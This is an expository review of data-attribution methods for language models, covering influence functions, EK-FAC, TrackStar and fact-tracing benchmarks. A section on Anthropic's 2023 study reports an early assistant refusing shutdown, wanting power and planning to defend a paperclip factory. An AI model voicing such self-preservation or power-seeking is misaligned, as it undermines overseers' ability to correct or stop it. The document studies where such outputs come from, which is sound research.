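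The estimates were also at fault. With half the data removed and the noise averaged out, influence functions still did worse than SOURCE, and their scores on CIFAR-10 were almost unrelated to the datamodel weights. Part of this weakness comes from relying on one network, since averaging over ten helped considerably. MAGIC's success suggests that another part comes from calculating an example's effect from the finished network's curvature, because MAGIC uses the same linear extrapolation as influence functions but takes the slope from the training run itself. None of these papers repeated the 2021 experiments on the same networks, so the evidence does not show exactly how much each cause contributed.

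The old estimates do well on the new test, which compares them with the PBRF, but this does not show that they predict the results of retraining. Datamodels can predict those results accurately with 300,000 training runs, and MAGIC can with three to five per query. TRAK and SOURCE need less computation but are less accurate. Even three runs per query are impractical for a language model that takes months to train, so researchers who want to trace the behaviour of such models have mostly had to use influence functions.

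## Influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter language model

In August 2023 the AI company Anthropic published *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, in which Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

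A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. A query here consists of a prompt and a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" and "George Washington". The quantity of interest, $f$, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the completion. A training example is a sequence of 512 tokens from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Grosse and colleagues score each sequence $z$ with the damped Gauss-Newton formula:

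$$-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The score estimates how much $f$ would rise if training included one more copy of the sequence, so a positive score now means that the extra copy would make the completion more likely. A score of 1 would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 by about 1.1.

Two parts of the formula take too much computation at this scale. The first is the multiplication by the inverse matrix, for which LiSSA is too slow, especially as it has to start again for every query. The second is the gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which must be computed separately for each candidate sequence. Doing this for the entire pretraining collection would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, which cost millions of dollars, and the usual procedure would repeat it for every query.

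### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC, a method from 2015 for speeding up training, makes the inverse manageable by replacing the curvature matrix with much smaller ones. It first sets every entry that pairs weights from different layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately. But the blocks are still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries.

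K-FAC then uses the fact that a weight's gradient is a product of two numbers. For the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, it is $a_jg_i$, where $a_j$ is the value of the input (its activation) and $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Each entry of the block is an average, over the data, of the product of two such gradients, and K-FAC splits that average in two:

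$$\text{mean}(a_ja_k\,g_ig_l)\approx\text{mean}(a_ja_k)\times\text{mean}(g_ig_l)$$

The split would be exact if the activations and the output gradients were statistically independent. It leaves one matrix for pairs of activations and one for pairs of output gradients, each with a million entries in the example. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the block. K-FAC computes the output gradients for tokens sampled from the model's predictions, not for the tokens that actually came next, because the average equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian only with sampled tokens.

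K-FAC's split of the curvature into an activation factor and an output-gradient factor can be far off, even for a layer with a single weight. Suppose one example has an activation of 1 and an output gradient of 3, and another has an activation of 3 and an output gradient of 1. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, which is 3 for both examples, so the true curvature (the mean squared gradient) is 9. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared activation of 5 by the mean squared output gradient of 5 and gets 25. If both values were 1 for the first example and 3 for the second, the true curvature would be 41, but K-FAC would still give 25.

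EK-FAC, from 2018, corrects these values. A curvature matrix can be described by its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along them. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but computes the curvature along each one as the mean squared gradient in that direction. For the single weight, this gives exactly 9 or 41. A layer has as many directions as weights, so the corrected values take no more memory than the layer itself. EK-FAC does not correct the directions, so it is still an approximation in larger layers.

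Multiplying a query's gradient by the inverse is then quick. The program expresses the gradient in these directions, divides each component by the curvature plus the damping, and converts the result back. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. If a layer had only two directions, with curvatures of 9 and 1, the damping would be 0.5, and a gradient component of 1 would become 0.11 in the first direction and 0.67 in the second.

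The correction matters more in language models, because a layer applies the same weights to every token and its gradient is a sum over all of them. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the mean square of this sum is 512 times that of one token if the tokens' contributions are independent, and 262,144 times if they are identical. Some directions are probably closer to the first case and others to the second. The Anthropic team built the two small matrices as if the tokens were independent, then used the full sums to measure the curvature along each direction.

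The team made two further approximations to save memory. In a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, EK-FAC's matrices take 5.25 times the memory of the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they split each of the two small matrices into two blocks, which slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC in a test on a smaller model. They also computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so their scores exclude any influence through those weights.

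### Searching millions of sequences

EK-FAC needs fitting only once per model. After that, most of the computation goes into the gradients of the candidate sequences, and Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it.

TF-IDF filtering discards most sequences before computing any gradients. It uses a version of BM25, a standard text-search formula, which ranks sequences by the tokens they share with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. A shared token adds

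$$\log\left(\frac{C-c+0.5}{c+0.5}+1\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of documents and $c$ the number that contain the token. Among a million documents, a token found in ten of them adds 11.5, and a token found in half of them adds 0.7. The team kept the top 10,000 sequences for each query. This saves a great deal of work, but it settles in advance what kind of influence the search can find, since a passage on the same theme in different words is unlikely to pass the filter.

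Query batching avoids that bias. A training sequence's gradient does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and reused for many queries, provided that all of their vectors (the query gradients multiplied by the inverse matrix) fit in memory at once. Each vector is as large as the MLP part of the model, so it has to be compressed. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the query's vector contains a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, or a million numbers. A rank-32 approximation replaces it with the product of a 1,000-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-1,000 matrix, which together hold 64,000 numbers. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores from the compressed matrices correlated highly with the uncompressed scores, and hundreds of queries could share one scan of the training data.

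From a sample, the team estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. That was still a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

### Checking the estimates

Retraining the language models without chosen sequences would have taken far too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared their influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local adjustment of a finished model that the damped formula approximates. They tested small networks trained on tables and images, and a language model with 810 million parameters. In every test, estimates from EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than those from a plain product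 of gradients. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was far faster, because its preparation is done once and reused for every query. For the language model, the sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared tokens with the query, while those ranked highest by the plain product had no noticeable relation to it.

The comparison is good evidence that the fast calculation can replace the slow one, but the team explicitly left open whether either predicts the effect of training on different data. A later test gives some idea of the answer. In *Bergson*, a paper describing a software library from the research group EleutherAI, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and retrained it 400 times to measure the linear datamodelling score. EK-FAC scored 0.26, SOURCE 0.39 and MAGIC 0.98. EK-FAC's ranking of the retrained models was therefore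 better than chance but weak, even though GPT-2 is over 400 times smaller than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model.

### Many small influences

The team studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. None of them is the model behind Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant.

For most queries, the highest scores followed a power law, in which the number of sequences above a given score falls as a fixed power of that score. The fit used the top 500 scores from more than 5 million sequences. For a query about shutting down an AI, the exponent was 2.28, which means that about 2.4 times as many sequences score above a given value as above twice that value. This interpretation of the exponent matches the paper's statement that the standard deviation is infinite, whereas the formula printed there would make it finite. Rare sequences therefore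 account for much of the total influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query.

Even so, no single sequence explained a completion. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model, and none of the eight queries plotted had a sequence above 1. If a completion has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, its log-probability is about −42, and a sequence with a score of 0.1 shifts that by about a quarter of 1%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned such completions from many sequences.

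They also checked whether the method could detect memorisation. For six famous passages that the assistant could complete, the top sequences always contained the passage. A copy of the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but a book review quoting the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009. The Tolstoy completion is much shorter, and the line probably appears in so many documents that one more copy adds little, as with the duplicated patient in the hospital data. A low score for one sequence therefore does not rule out memorisation of a text that has many copies. Apart from such passages, the team found no answer that copied a whole sentence or the flow of a paragraph, even in the filtered lists, which favour near-copies.

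### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences share short strings of tokens with this text but little else. One contains the claim that an Israeli government has "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence is a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, faces the crew's departure, and the next is about a man close to death in a desert. Both involve a wish to survive, as the query does, but use very few of its words.

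Other queries gave a similar contrast. The table describes sequences that the paper prints for the smallest and largest models, with their scores.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant rejects a deal that trades safety for helpfulness | A comment on parody with the phrase "race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on setting goals for AI agents (0.126) |
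| Word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit over the clips that held a lift (0.411) | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Search algorithm with disguised variable names | The letters A, B and C repeated (0.149) | The same algorithm in another programming language (0.015) |
| Plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper" repeated (0.910) | An essay on AI that hides its abilities (0.075) |
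| How inflation is measured | An economics text with the answer (0.122) | An economics text with the answer (0.055) |

The difference is largest for reasoning and dialogue. For a simple fact like the inflation measure, even the smallest model's list contains the answer. The larger model's printed scores are also lower in every row, which fits the idea that a single sequence matters less to it.

In compiling these lists, Grosse and colleagues set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens. These often looked irrelevant, and the researchers do not know whether they reflect errors in the method or real effects. Some of the printed examples ranked second, third or fourth on their lists. Crowdworkers who read the top sequences for seven queries found most of them relevant, but they did not rate random sequences for comparison. Grosse and colleagues checked the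 estimates against the PBRF only on models of up to 810 million parameters, so the thematic matches come from a model whose estimates nobody had validated.

A test with translated queries depends less on how people interpret the lists. For each model, the team took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for a query about the composition of water, translated both queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences against the translations. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Because each model had its own ten sequences, part of this growth may come from differences between the sequences rather than better generalisation between languages. The sample of two queries is also small.

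### Influence by layer and by token

EK-FAC treats layers separately, so an influence score is a sum with one term per layer. Averaged over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries, the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model contributed about equally, but individual queries differed. Influence on simple facts and memorised quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on mathematics, code and translation was concentrated in the middle layers.

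When Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to the middle third of the network, the top sequences were the most abstract. In one query, an assistant says it wants to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". The top sequence was a text on business organisations containing those words when they used only the upper layers, and an article on why a machine with a goal would try to preserve its own existence when they used only the middle layers. Methods that score only the last layer, as in Epifano and colleagues' reply to the 2021 test, would miss these more abstract sequences in a language model.

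A score also divides into one term per token, which helps to locate the relevant sentence in a long sequence. Highlights showing these terms are easy to misread because they fall on the token before the one being predicted. If "George" matters in "President George Washington", the highlight falls on "President". Attention can also gather information from a whole sentence at a punctuation mark, which then appears influential. The team could learn little from the sign of a single token's term.

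### Reversed word order

The top sequences for the query about the first president consistently mention the office before the name. To test whether the order matters, Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about fictional things, so the model could not already know the answer. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". They scored sentences that had never been in the training data as if each were added to it.

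Rewordings kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Leaving out the name reduced the influence to almost nothing. With the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", some influence remained, but deleting the words about the presidency did not change it, so it came from the name alone. The same happened with a sentence about an invented substance made of two invented elements.

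The pattern also held for translation. For a query with an English text followed by its Mandarin translation, the most influential sequences mostly had English first. Reversing the order within a sequence usually cut its influence by a factor of ten or more, though in one printed example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

The team's suggested explanation is that the model processes the words it has already read starting in the lower layers, but forms the details of the next word in the upper layers. Training on a sentence that starts with George Washington would therefore change how the lower layers represent the name, without helping the upper layers produce it.

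The experiment measured estimated influence, and the estimate has a related limitation. The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, so it cannot represent learning that needs several layers to change together. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that training might transfer a fact from one word order to the other in this way, in which case the scores would still be near zero. Training a model on the reversed sentences and then asking it for the name would show whether the fact transfers in that model.

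### What the role-play lists support

Three queries come from answers in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant talked like a dangerous AI. In one it refused to be shut down, in another it planned to defend a paperclip factory against attempts to stop production, and in the third it said it wanted power and resources. For the largest model, the most influential training sequences for the shutdown query were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being. For the other two queries, almost all were articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI.

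Grosse and colleagues interpret this as imitation at an abstract level, since they found no near-identical sentences. They consider it weak evidence against the alternative, that the model pursued a goal and planned for it. If the model had planned, they reason, sequences about complex plans might have appeared among the most influential, and they saw none. They concede that when a model learns a skill from a great many examples, no single sequence may rank near the top.

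The lists support a narrower claim than either hypothesis, about where the content came from. They are much weaker evidence of how the model produced it. An article about an AI that turns the world into paperclips supplies ideas and vocabulary that make the factory plan more probable, whether the model copies a familiar character or reasons its way to the plan. The lists also do not establish that the model would have answered differently without the articles, because nobody retrained a model without them.

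The answers also came from a larger assistant, not from the models analysed. The assistant had gone through fine-tuning, further training that turns a pretrained model into a helpful one. The scores estimate how training examples affect the probability that smaller pretrained models give to the assistant's words. The paper therefore presents its results as evidence of how such a response became part of the model's repertoire before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant chose it. Extending the method to this stage is difficult because the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on the starting parameters and the optimiser, which influence functions ignore.

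### Compressed gradients and better curvature

A scan with query batching discards each training gradient after use, so new queries need a new scan. LoGra (Choe and colleagues, 2025) makes the gradients small enough to store. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a layer's gradient is built from activations and output gradients, so it is enough to multiply each of these by a small random matrix before combining them. For example, if the activations are 1 and 2 and the output gradients are 3 and 1, the full gradient has the entries 3, 1, 6 and 2. Projecting the activations with weights 1 and −1 gives −1, projecting the output gradients with weights 1 and 1 gives 4, and the product is −4. Applying the combined weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 to the four entries also gives −4, so the program never has to build the full gradient. If the activations and output gradients are each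 projected to 64 numbers, a layer with a million weights needs 4,096 numbers per sequence.

Grosse and colleagues doubted that compressing gradients with a projection would work well, because multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, and a projection discards most of them. The evidence so far suggests a moderate loss. In Quirke and colleagues' test on GPT-2, TrackStar, an influence method with compressed gradients, scored 0.18, against 0.26 for uncompressed EK-FAC. The two methods differ in other ways, so compression may not be the only cause.

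Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, examined the other half of the calculation, the curvature. They tested each approximation behind K-FAC separately, on fully connected networks trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits. More accurate curvature estimates consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. The result supports Anthropic's choice of method, although these networks are far smaller than a language model.

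They also review the assumption that layers can be treated separately. A theoretical result suggests that the entries this assumption neglects shrink, relative to the others, as the number of possible outputs grows. The assumption would then suit language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens, but the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before any training.

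Some work also supports leaving curvature out. *Under the Influence* includes a plain gradient comparison among its three options and argues that it may be less naive than it sounds. Wei and colleagues had found that a plain product of gradients often best matched the early part of further training. These results can all be right, because the value of the curvature correction depends on what the scores should predict.

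### Training on the output instead

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the procedure. They train the model a little on its own output and measure how the loss on the training data changes. The reversal relies on the product in the influence formula staying the same when the query and the training example are swapped. For the mean of four numbers, a query at 1 has a gradient of 3 and the training number 10 has a gradient of −6, so their product is −18 in either order.

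The DABGO method makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy on the output for ten steps, which lowers the output's loss, and trains the other for ten steps in the opposite direction, which raises it. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies, so a high-scoring example may have made the output less likely. DABGO uses only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, a shortcut that gave poor estimates for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

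The tests used two small GPT-2-style models, trained from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. To compare methods, the researchers trained the model for a single step on each method's top examples and measured how much the probability of the output changed in either direction. The table gives this change as a percentage of the original probability. Gecko ranks texts by the similarity of their embeddings.

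| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

DABGO did best with 20 examples on both collections, but BM25, which only matches words, found a better single example on Wikipedia. On the literary texts, one step on a random example already changed the probability by 43%, so that model is very unstable and every number in those columns is partly noise. TrackStar also ran without its usual adjustment of the curvature to the query. In a stricter test, Berdoz and colleagues removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples for four outputs and retrained the Gutenberg model. Removing DABGO's examples raised the loss on those outputs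 more than removing the other methods' examples did. This is the right kind of test, but four outputs is a very small sample.

DABGO needs no gradients for the training data, only the loss of each example under two copies of the model. Both copies are specific to one query, so each new query needs another pass over the training data. Grosse and colleagues judged that avoiding gradients saves only a small constant factor in computation. With hundreds of queries, a gradient scan that handles them in batches could take less computation than DABGO.

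### Scale and cost in 2026

Researchers can now run EK-FAC on a model of this size without writing their own software. Liu and colleagues ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Their library processed training sequences 3.2 times as fast, on average, as the fastest competing library. Part of the speedup comes from choosing, for each layer and operation, whether to use the full gradient or the two matrices multiplied to produce it. For a sequence of $T$ tokens and a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, the two matrices contain $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers and the full gradient contains $N_iN_o$. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices are smaller for sequences shorter than 500 tokens.

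The 110-billion-parameter run measured speed on only 512 sequences. To test accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters for one pass over 512 short sequences. They then replayed each run, leaving out a different one of 50 sequences each time. On GPT-2, Deng and colleagues' formula for AdamW had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, against 0.833 for MAGIC, and took less time. That correlation is high for single removals, partly because the tests replayed the same run and turned off sources of randomness. It gives little evidence about the effects of sequences used in the middle of a large model's pretraining.

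Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method that comes closest to following the whole training run within their budget. Users of a downloaded model can usually follow only their own fine-tuning, because developers usually release only the final parameters. Quirke and colleagues' largest example of this kind was a model with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. They used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Removing the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% were removed.

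Calculating gradients for the pretraining data still takes the most compute, since each sequence needs at least one gradient calculation. Compressed gradients can be stored and reused for later queries. With 4,096 numbers per layer, 100 layers and two bytes per number, ten million sequences would take about 8 terabytes, which is affordable. But the gradients depend on the model's parameters, so they must be recalculated for each new version of the model.

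## Tracing facts and reasoning to pretraining documents

The Anthropic team judged its lists of influential sequences mostly by reading them. Questions with a known answer allow a stricter test. If a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA", a researcher can check whether the highest-scoring passages state that fact. Two studies at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, did this for models with billions of parameters. One of them also covered calculations, which a model could work out without having read the answer.

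### Planted facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, named this task fact tracing and built a benchmark for it. Because nobody knows which pretraining text taught a model a given fact, they fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with annotated facts. They kept the facts that the model could complete after fine-tuning but not before, assuming it had learned them from those sentences.

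Each attribution method then had to find the correct sentences. The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. If the first correct sentences for three questions are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. BM25, the text-search formula that Anthropic had used as a filter, scored 0.78 without using the model. The gradient method TracIn scored at most 0.62, and a comparison of the model's internal activations scored 0.64.

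Akyürek and colleagues suspected that two features of the test favoured BM25. The questions shared many words with the sentences, and mT5 had already been pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have had little left to learn about the facts. They removed both features by inventing facts about entities with names such as "entity-4", also written "IV-entity". TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 on these facts, and BM25 scored 0.88.

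The test was also easier than a real search because, to save computation, the gradient methods ranked only a few hundred sentences per question, including all the correct ones. Their scores are therefore upper limits.

### How BM25 ranks passages

For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, BM25 adds up a term for each word $t$ that they share:

$$\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{n_t}{n_t+k\,(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar\ell)}$$

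$w_t$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words, $n_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and $\ell/\bar\ell$ is the passage's length relative to the average. The settings $k$ and $b$ are often about 1.2 and 0.75. Suppose "Carleton" occurs in ten of a million passages and "country" in 100,000, which gives weights of 11.5 and 2.3. In a passage of average length, one mention of "Carleton" adds 5.2 to the score, while ten mentions of "country" add 2.1.

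Names are usually the rarest words in a question about a fact, and any sentence that states the fact is likely to contain them. BM25 is therefore a strong baseline, but it ignores meaning. *FASTTRACK* (2024), a paper on another fact-tracing method, gives an example in which BM25's second result contradicts the statement in the query. The paper also reports that BM25's precision and recall both fell sharply when the questions were paraphrased.

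BM25 would return the same passages even for a model that had never learned the fact, so its results are evidence about what the corpus contains, not about what the model learned from it.

### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the test to a complete pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their four-step method, TrackStar, scores every passage without sampling or a word filter.

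1. It computes the gradient of the loss for a passage or a question, using all the parameters except the token embeddings. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser recorded during training, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate.
2. It compresses the gradient with random matrices to 65,536 numbers. The compressed gradients of all 365 million passages take up 87 terabytes.
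3. It multiplies the result by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is built from products of compressed gradients and stands in for the Hessian.
4. It scales the result to a length of 1.

The score of a passage $z$ for a question $q$ is then

$$\frac{g(z)\cdot g(q)}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(q)\rVert},\qquad g(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

where $P$ is the random projection and $V$ holds the average squared gradient of each parameter.

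The matrix $R$ mixes gradients from the training passages with gradients from the questions. Questions about the same kind of fact share a template, so their gradients have large components in common. For example, questions that ask which country a place is in all end in "is located in the following country:". Without the mixing, passages that resembled the template were retrieved for many questions, whatever the fact. The mixing shrinks roughly the 1,000 largest shared components.

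The last step scales each compressed gradient to unit length, because long passages tend to have large gradients. Suppose the question's compressed gradient is (1, 0), a long and mostly irrelevant passage has (10, 30), and a short relevant one has (3, 1). The plain products are 10 and 3, which puts the long passage first. After scaling, the scores are 0.32 and 0.95, which puts the short passage first. In the search of C4, this scaling raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252, and the matrix $R$ raised it to 0.338.

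The drawback of scaling is that the score no longer estimates how much the loss would change. Influence functions are at least meant to estimate that change, though their estimates may be far off. A TrackStar score of 0.3 can only be used to rank one passage against another.

### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 5,415 facts, using two measures. The first is whether the retrieved passages state the fact. For C4, a separate language model judged this, and a manual check found it wrong on 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. For the second measure, they took the finished model, trained it for one step on a single retrieved passage, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change over each method's top ten passages, with Gecko's embedding search for comparison.

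| Method | 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated sentences that state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
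| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but worse at finding text that raises the probability the model assigns to it. The most surprising result is in the first row, where training on a sentence that correctly states the fact raised that probability less than training on the passages TrackStar chose, many of which do not state the fact.

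The top passages show where the extra probability may come from. For "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa", the top passage is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", it states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For a Dutch poet's native language, it gives his birthplace, Amsterdam. Such passages can strengthen a guess based on a name, a type of answer or a related fact. Among facts of medium frequency, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Some results were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

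The second measure is also biased. It changes a finished model, so it captures what Wei and colleagues call sensitivity rather than contribution. If thousands of passages have already taught the model that Munich is in Germany, one more will barely change the model, even though it would not know the fact without them. In the Wikipedia test, TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 1.42% for facts the model got wrong and by 0.69% for facts it got right, which fits this explanation.

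The measure is also close to what gradient methods calculate, since the product of two gradients estimates how one training step on the passage changes the question's loss. It therefore favors TrackStar over BM25, much as comparison with the PBRF favors influence functions. But not every gradient method scores well on it. In C4, training on passages chosen by the product without scaling or $R$ raised the probability by only 0.04%.

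In later tests by Berdoz and colleagues, BM25 did better than TrackStar on a similar measure. Those tests used much smaller models and ran TrackStar without the mixture in $R$, so they don't refute the result on C4, but they do suggest that TrackStar's lead depends on its settings or on the size of the model.

Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training. They conclude that better models rely more on text that states a fact.

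The search of the entire corpus also showed how much small tests can overstate a method's performance. TRAK, which averages over several networks, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

### Facts and calculations in Command R

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that solves a small maths problem repeats a solution it has read or applies a method it has learned from many documents. They studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters and the same training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller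 model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers chose types of problem that each model solved at least 80% of the time.

For every question, they used EK-FAC, the factored curvature method from the Anthropic study, to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. These documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, were sampled at random from across the whole training run. They did the same for 20 control questions per model that resembled the others but needed neither recall nor calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

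Each question thus has a list of 5 million scores, and the lists for two questions can be correlated. If a document helps with one slope question because it explains slopes, it should also help with other slope questions. The table counts the pairs of same-type questions whose correlation was higher than every correlation between a question of that type and a question of another type.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above that level |
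|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

In the smaller model, slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with one another, compared with 0.06 for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues concede that superficial similarity mostly explains the correlation for linear equations.

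They then searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question's answer, using keywords, a larger language model and their own reading. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, which *Under the Influence* combines into a range of 30–55%. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the larger model's more obscure questions. They had also chosen the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a document that makes a wrong answer more likely need not contain the right one.

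For the reasoning questions, the complete answer appeared twice in the smaller model's lists and never in the larger model's. (The paper also gives 7.4% for the smaller model, which does not match two out of 40.) The lists did contain documents that show a method. For the slope questions, explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. A page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

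Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solve such problems by applying procedures learned from documents with similar reasoning, not by looking up the answers. For slopes, the number of possible questions also suggests that the models did not look up whole answers. Even if the answer has to be a whole number, there are millions of possible questions with two-digit coordinates, so if a model solves 80% of them, its training data can hardly have included every solution. The influence scores are needed for the further claim about which documents taught the method.

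### Other explanations for the pattern

The sample may have missed the documents that matter most. If the pretraining data contained a trillion tokens, a sample of 2.5 billion would be 0.25% of the data, and a fact stated in 100 documents would have only a 22% chance of appearing in it. Any such sample would include general explanations of slopes but could easily miss a worked solution to one particular problem. Sampling alone could therefore make procedures look important and specific answers unimportant. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, partly because answers to many of the individual steps were in the sample and did not rank high.

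That reply is weaker for the larger model, because the researchers found no complete answer to any of its reasoning questions in the sample. The absence of answers from its top 500 documents is therefore no evidence about how it reasons. Of the seven documents they found with the answer to a single step, four were in the top 0.02%. For the smaller model, 9 of 43 such documents were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 documents that answered a factual question. These counts are small, but they show a difference of degree between facts and calculations rather than a clean split.

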